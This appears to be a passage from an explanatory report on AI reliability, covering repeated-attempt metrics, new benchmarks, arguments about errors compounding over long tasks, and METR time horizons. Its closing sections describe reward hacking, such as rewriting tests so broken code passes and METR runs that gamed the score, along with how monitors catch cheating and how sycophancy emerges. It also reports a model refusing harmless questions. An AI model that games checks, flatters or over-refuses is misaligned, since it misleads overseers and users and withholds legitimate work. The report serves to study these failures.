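A model that recommends walking to the car wash may recommend driving when someone asks again. A single accuracy figure hides this, so researchers ask each question several times and report two more numbers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

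pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.97 and k = 4, pass@k is 99.9999% and pass^k is 88.5%. The reliability gap is the difference between them, here about 11.5 percentage points.

These formulas assume that all questions are equally hard for the model. If a model instead always gets the same 97 of 100 questions right and the other three wrong, its accuracy, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 97%. Asking again would correct most of the first model's errors but none of this model's.

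### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test of how consistently models answer easy questions. They gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others require the model to sort a list, follow a formatting rule, or notice that an event in the question never happened. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions.

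The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, layout or clause order but require the same skill. Every model answered every question six times, without search or code execution.

The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers correctly 16 times in a row, four times on each of the four questions in a family. Kelly and colleagues estimate it from six answers to each question. If c of the six are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This chance is 1 if all six are right, 1/3 after one mistake, 1/15 after two and 0 after three or more. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 cuts it from 1 to 1/3. The model's overall score is the average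 over all 136 families.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%, and the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 18.6%. Small differences in single-attempt accuracy became large differences in family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Part of that gap came from refusals rather than reasoning. Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, apparently because it mistook harmless questions for unsafe ones, and this lowered its score by 4.4 points.

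Kelly and colleagues chose easy questions that some models had already failed. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and a variant only if it caused at least one failure among seven models. The scores therefore exaggerate how often models fail the ordinary questions that people send them. However, the selection did not target the newest models, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

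The comparison with people is also less unfavorable to the models than the test's name suggests. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper, and the researchers discarded any question that fewer than three of them solved. People answered the remaining questions correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the top five models. Nobody asked people to repeat the questions or try the variants, so their family pass^4 is unknown, but it would surely be well below 100%, because people make slips too. Three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one.

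People and models find different things hard. On the full pool of original questions, before the researchers removed those that people found difficult, people scored lowest on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) and highest on vision (84%). On the final set of original questions, models averaged 98% on mathematics and symbol manipulation and 83% on vision. A model's results in mathematics are therefore a poor guide to how well it reads diagrams.

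### What independent errors would predict

GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors fell at random, it would get all of 16 attempts right with probability 0.978^16, or about 70%. It actually does so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must cluster.

Errors may cluster on individual questions, so that a model that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 on single questions, 97.5%, already takes this into account. If failing one question in a family did not affect the chance of failing the other three, the expected score would be that figure raised to the fourth power, or 90.4%, which is close to the actual score. The table gives both predictions, calculated from the published results, for seven of the models.

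| Model | Right on a single attempt | Prediction if all 16 attempts are independent | Prediction if only the four questions are independent | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
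| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 18.6% |

The leading models' errors cluster strongly on individual questions and only slightly within families. A model that couldn't count objects at all would fail most of the questions in a counting family. But among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question, and the model got the other three right all six times. The models have the skill but fail to apply it to a particular picture or wording.

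Models from different companies often fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three together for 11. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Kelly and colleagues checked that family by hand, and when they used Claude Fable 5.2 to review the failures, it flagged only 3% of wrong answers as possibly right. Still, a faulty question would add about the same number of errors to every model's total, so it would make up a larger share of the best model's few errors.

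Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail easy tasks for lack of ability, because the top eleven models all scored 100% on family pass@4, the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts across a family of four pictures. This standard is lenient, since a model can meet it without ever reading one of the four pictures correctly. The results for single questions are more revealing. GPT-6.2 Astra is right on 97.8% of single attempts, at least once in four on 97.9% of questions, and all four times on 97.5%. It therefore fails roughly eleven of the 544 questions nearly every time, and asking again almost never helps.

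Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, succeeds at least once in four attempts on 83.6% of questions but every time on only 52.6%. Much of its trouble is inconsistency between runs, so repeated attempts would help it a good deal if something could pick out the right answers. The two models need different remedies, even though both have what Kelly and colleagues call a reliability gap.

### Letters, chance and pictures

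Models fail some easy questions because they process text as tokens, which don't show the individual letters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A model must learn separately which letters each token contains. Spelling the word out letter by letter solves most of the problem, because each letter then becomes its own token, which the model can count, reverse or compare.

A chain of thought lets the model do this and helps with other tasks that follow a fixed procedure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised family pass^4 by an average of 26 points on editing and reversing strings, 29 points on obeying constraints and 22 points on sorting. The extra reasoning can be short. On mathematics and symbol manipulation, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 57.2% at low effort and 98.3% at its highest setting, where it averaged about 200 reasoning tokens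 per question across the whole test.

A model's final answer does not always match its written chain of thought. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made an error while carrying out a simple text procedure, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model derived the right result step by step and then gave a different answer.

Random sampling also causes errors, since one unlucky token near the start can lead to a wrong answer. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got right only some of the time, and the other half came from questions that it got wrong all six times. Longer reasoning can reduce chance errors because the model may correct a slip before answering. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, but if the most probable answer is wrong, the model will repeat it.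 Small chance errors matter more in long tasks, where one can spoil everything that follows.

Most of the remaining errors come from weak vision. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Claude Fable 5.2 was also one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon sorted the same failures and put the visual share at 72%. Most of the questions include pictures, which partly explains the high share, but the scores also show the weakness. Among the top nine models, family pass^4 ranged from 83% to 97% on text-only families and from 64% to 89% on families with pictures.

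Raising reasoning effort from low to high added an average of only 1.9 points on counting objects and 2.0 points on following arrows and pointers. This is probably because the written reasoning can only use what the network has already extracted from the image. If the network registers two overlapping keys on a ring as one, the total will be wrong even if the addition is correct. Hidden or overlapping objects played a part in 16% of the failures, and in 40% the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Errors that small suggest weak vision more than confusion about the task, although some researchers see weak vision as a sign that models lack understanding.

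### Familiar problems with altered details

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose key condition had been changed. The wrong answer to the car-wash question and the mix-up between Fermi and Einstein are the same kind of failure.

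In 2024, researchers at Apple led by Iman Mirzadeh built a test called GSM-Symbolic from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, and a program filled in new names and numbers without changing the steps of the solution. Models generally scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one batch of new versions to the next.

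The researchers also added clauses that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered scores by up to 65%, and the researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

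Critics thought this went too far. GPT-4o, one of the stronger models in the test, scored almost as well when only the names and numbers changed, and many of the smaller drops could have been chance. Larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a model had memorised the originals. The drops on questions with irrelevant clauses are harder to explain in these ways, because even the strongest models lost points on them. But a student who expects every detail in an exam question to matter might make the same mistake.

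*Humanity's First Exam* gives some idea of how later models cope with such changes, although its questions are different. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, which means it almost always answered the original question and all three variants correctly, four times each. Surface changes to a simple text problem are no longer much of an obstacle for the best model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.3% on the same families, so some models still have difficulty, and the altered riddles show that familiar wording still occasionally misleads models.

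For a long time, people did better than models on trick questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people with no specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on it. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that this was higher than any model's score, the best being Claude Fable's 81.9%, but has since crossed that statement out. The lead was never very secure, because 1.8 points is about four questions in 200, and nine people are too few to establish a human average that precisely. SimpleBench scores are also averages over five runs, so they do not show how many questions a model gets right every time.

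### ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried to remove all familiar patterns. The test consists of 135 small turn-based games, each designed by hand to be unlike existing ones. Players get no instructions or stated goal, so they must try the controls, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, plan how to get there and apply what they have learned to later levels. At least two people without special training solved each game. The score depends on the number of actions as well as the levels completed, so a player who takes many actions to win earns little.

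The best models did very poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the benchmark's public games. It wrote out a winning strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

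Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how it could help. One game requires the player to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had identified a control that turned the bucket, and by its sixth, one that dipped it in paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea. Models make the same mistake when they answer an altered riddle as if it were the original, but here the mistake lasts for hundreds of moves.

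Even winning a level could hurt performance on the next. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter on that level, but the second required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus 4.7 kept a version of its old theory and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a false theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often found the right idea and then moved on to others. GPT-5.5 did not show its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a mode that prompted it to explain itself. It may have played differently in that mode, which makes the comparison a little uneven.

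Some of the failure came from the harness that connected the models to the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described running GPT-5.6 Sol with a different harness, which kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. No leading model had got past the first level of the bucket-and-paint game with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. Part of the apparent inability to work out the rules was therefore a failure to retain them between moves.

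GPT-6 Astra's September scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with preserved reasoning, fit this explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that more reasoning effort made a large difference only with the standard harness, where the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With preserved reasoning, it was above 98% at both. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It did so by turning each game into a short set of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the pieces, which the models from the spring had failed to do.

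Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the gap between the two scores is a reason to discount the higher one. He is right that the model and harness together produce a near-perfect score, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model contributed little. A harness that preserves reasoning gives no hints about the games, and it helps only if the reasoning is worth preserving. Scores with the standard harness also rose from below 1% to 62.7% within months.

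The gap has not closed since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% with preserved reasoning, but that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with preserved reasoning and 49.8% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the prize for the year's best paper. They gave a model a record of everything it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

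Success no longer depends on the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open-source model on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which it can consult after earlier moves have dropped out of its context window.

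These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data. They don't show that a model will handle unfamiliar work equally well outside a game, where the rules may change and there is no signal that a level is complete. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. GPT-6.2 Astra can work out the rules of every game in the third version, but it still gets a handful of one-minute questions wrong nearly every time.

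## How errors build up over long chains of steps

A model that gets 98% of one-minute questions right may still fail at an afternoon's work, which can take hundreds of steps, because a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since at least 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that this dooms language models. He reasons that a model generates each token from the ones before it, so every token is another chance to leave the set of correct answers, and a long enough answer will almost certainly do so.

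### The compounding argument

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happens on the other steps, and that nothing ever repairs an error. Then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. That chance falls to one half after

n = ln(1/2) / ln p

steps, which is about 69 when p = 0.99 and about 693 when p = 0.999. If the steps are tokens, 693 of them fill roughly a page. Better training can raise p, but as long as p stays below 1, a long enough answer will still fail. LeCun's slides for a seminar in September 2025, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, call the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

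Now suppose the system catches and repairs 90% of its errors before they do any harm. At p = 0.99, ten steps in every thousand go wrong. The system repairs nine of them and one remains, so it does as well as a system with p = 0.999 and no repair.

| Success per step | Errors repaired | Steps until the chance of success is one half | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 69 | 0.004% |
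| 99% | 90% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.9% | None | 693 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 6,931 | 90% |

LeCun's algebra is correct, but it depends on three assumptions that fail in practice: the chance of error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. Miranda (2026) sets out these assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*.

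The chance of error varies between tokens, most of which are easy. A model is unlikely to get the next word wrong after "The capital of France is", but its choice of method for a proof may determine everything that follows. Errors also cluster, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on repeated easy questions. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

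The third assumption matters most. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice it and correct it. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that the probability of error then rises and falls again, which could not happen if errors only accumulated. Claude could hardly have helped produce a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), if mistakes could not be repaired.

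Miranda proposes an alternative model in which a system can move back and forth between being on track and off track. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 10% chance of getting back, the chance of being on track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, instead of falling to zero as the task gets longer. Miranda suggests measuring how success falls with task length in real systems to see which model fits better.

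Whether an agent can recover from an error probably depends on the task. An agent that misreads a file can read it again, but one that emails the wrong customer can't take the email back. The agent also needs some sign of the mistake, such as a failed test or a contradiction. Without one, LeCun's formula is more accurate.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which seemed to show that long reasoning breaks down. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make harder by adding one piece at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and never place a larger disk on a smaller one.

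To move the largest disk, the player must first move the other n − 1 disks onto the spare peg. After moving the largest, the player must move the n − 1 disks again to put them on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1,

which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so five disks take 31 moves, seven take 127, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

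In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 attempts from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

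On the smallest puzzles, models without a chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but past a certain size both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Models given the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still failed at about the same size.

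Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, saw this as confirmation of his argument, which he has made since 1998, that neural networks can generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he notes that Claude solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and the eight-disk version almost never. Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, and Marcus concludes that models that still can't are very unlikely to lead to AGI.

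### Which objections hold

The objection that the models ran out of space holds only for the largest puzzles. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks. The revised version of Apple's paper leaves out towers of more than 12 disks. Listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. Someone repeating the experiment did catch a model writing that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. But early stopping doesn't fit the eight-disk results well, because the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

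Lawsen was right that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution, yet the models lost marks for failing them. Apple's revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The main finding still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes just 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but weaker evidence that they could have discovered it, since many such programs are on the web. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus compares the models to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, and counts any success with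 code as a win for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

According to Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Lawsen's comment began as a joke and contains mathematical errors. Even so, the unsolvable puzzles were not a valid test, and Apple itself withdrew them.

Marcus takes most seriously the objection that many people would also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He replies that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and that nobody would accept a calculator that sometimes failed to carry the one. This is a reasonable demand, but it is stricter than the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, under which AI must match a well-educated adult. Under that definition, one slip in 255 moves done without paper would barely count against a model.

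Compounding doesn't explain the collapse either. If Claude completed 127 moves 80% of the time and its accuracy per move stayed the same, it should have completed 255 moves about 64% of the time. It almost never did. DeepSeek-R1 also failed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so random sampling didn't cause the collapse. With sampling, it did slightly better, solving 18% of the puzzles. The way the models worked must have changed as the puzzle grew, and the shrinking chain of thought may be part of that change.

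Solution length also poorly predicted which puzzles the models would fail. Claude was nearly perfect on the 31-move, five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, usually by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. Lawsen thinks solution length is the wrong measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among many options. The experiment can't determine which explanation is right. The models also date from early 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed reveal little about current models.

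### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model can fail a long task because it has no good plan or because it carries out a good plan badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured execution separately by removing the need to plan. They gave each model all the information it needed, including a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

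Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without an error less than half the time. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, noticeably lower than on its first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

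Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The length of the conversation or the model's own earlier errors might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when every past answer was right, so length accounted for some of the decline. It fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed almost perfectly in a long, error-free conversation, but past errors still made them less accurate.

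Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of wrong sums usually goes on to include more. For any system that relies on repair, this is worse than LeCun's formula implies. The formula assumes that the first error ruins the task, so a second does no further damage. But when a system can recover, each uncorrected error makes the next one more likely and leaves more to correct.

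Reasoning models didn't have this weakness. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with a chain of thought were equally accurate whether the history contained only errors or none. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. Their earlier reasoning had also been removed from the conversation, so they worked out each turn without referring to their past answers.

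Other remedies worked less well. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because the checks used up space and contained errors of their own. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only a little. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped more, but that is possible only when older turns no longer matter.

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six words. The longest lists were 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If accuracy per step was constant, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one error in 540 steps and GPT-5 one in 9,800. On a test of single steps, they would have scored 99.8% and 99.99% and looked almost equal, yet GPT-5 could handle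 a task 18 times as long. The formula that LeCun uses to argue that long tasks are hopeless also implies that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible.

These results help explain one of Apple's findings. If a model knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but fails in carrying out the moves, giving it the algorithm won't help. But the addition task is much simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed runs on three more realistic tests of agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that such judgments are subjective. In one run, an agent searching an online shop kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results.

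### From hours to a working week

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the professionals took. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

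In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months. By May 2026, the best models were too capable for the tests, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, it published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

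A model fails about half the tasks at its 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR gave the best public models of early 2026 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 1.5 hours. Both figures are very uncertain, but across a range of models the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. If errors accumulated at a steady rate, it would be only about three times shorter. The models therefore fail short tasks more often than compounding predicts, which suggests that some tasks are hard for them for reasons other than length. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this: of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

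Estimates of the horizons also depend on how researchers analyse the data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

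### Tasks without a clear test of success

Unlike most paid work, METR's longer-established tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on long tasks, though Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects.

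In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents completed its own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

That is roughly even odds on tasks of about three hours, whereas METR's tests suggest even odds on tasks of about a week. The two figures come from different tasks and perhaps different models, but a more than tenfold gap needs explaining. Part of the gap is probably due to context. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer, while a researcher's requests often depend on earlier conversations and a familiar code base. Scoring also matters, because METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people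 judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

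Epoch found that in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These errors are unlike a slip in the Tower of Hanoi. METR's update points to similar weaknesses. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

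Errors of judgment like these are harder to repair than slips, because a report that leads with a minor finding doesn't fail a check the way a wrong sum does. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own draft may not fix the main faults.

Metavert reports that METR reviewed the passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. In those runs the model planned to get the score without doing the task, and it may have carried out that plan without a mistake.

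## How training gives models aims their makers did not intend

An agent that plans to get the score without doing the task has probably learned in training that this can work. Reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often can't directly measure what they want, such as software that works, so they reward something they can measure, such as software that passes its tests. The two usually go together, but when they differ, training reinforces the behaviour that scores well, even if it isn't what the developers wanted.

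### A reward that cheating maximises

A hypothetical model is learning to repair broken programs. A script runs each program's tests and gives the attempt a 1 if they all pass and a 0 otherwise. The model tries to repair the program in 99% of its attempts, and 40% of these succeed. In the other 1%, it leaves the fault in place and rewrites the tests to accept the broken program, and 95% of these attempts get a 1. Rewriting the tests is reward hacking, because it earns the score without repairing the program.

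In a simple form of reinforcement learning, developers keep the attempts that pass and train the model to imitate them. Cheating passes more often than honest work, so it makes up a larger share of the kept attempts than of all attempts. If cheating passes 95% of the time and honest work passes 40% of the time, each round multiplies the ratio of cheating to honest attempts by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375.

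| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Average score | Programs that now work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 5 | 43% | 64% | 23% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% | 0.7% |

Anyone watching only the average score would think training had gone very well. The example assumes the model gets no better at honest repair, though in practice it usually would. If its honest success rate reached 95% before cheating spread, cheating would lose its advantage.

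Developers can also use a monitor to catch cheating. If it detects a share d of cheats and gives them a 0, cheating scores 0.95(1 − d) on average, and it stops spreading once that average falls below the score for honest work. The monitor has to catch at least 58% of cheats when honest work succeeds 40% of the time, but only about 5% when honest work succeeds 90% of the time. When the task is impossible, honest work never scores, so the model can learn only from cheats that escape the monitor. Reward hacking is therefore most likely on tasks at or beyond the limit of a model's ability, which are also the tasks developers most want to train on.

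The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its tests of hacking skill. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal.

### Flattery

For open-ended requests, the score comes from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a number r, and the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

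P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with them over one that politely corrects them 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually also penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the initial odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β). If β = 0.2, a model that initially agreed half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time, far more often than the raters' 60% preference.

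In 2023, researchers at Anthropic led by Mrinank Sharma found in real data that raters were more likely to favour answers that matched the user's stated views. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised users extravagantly. OpenAI later traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

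A flattering model may also state falsehoods even when it can produce the right answer. For example, it may answer a neutral question correctly but give a wrong answer to a user who has already stated a mistaken opinion.

### Narrow training that spreads

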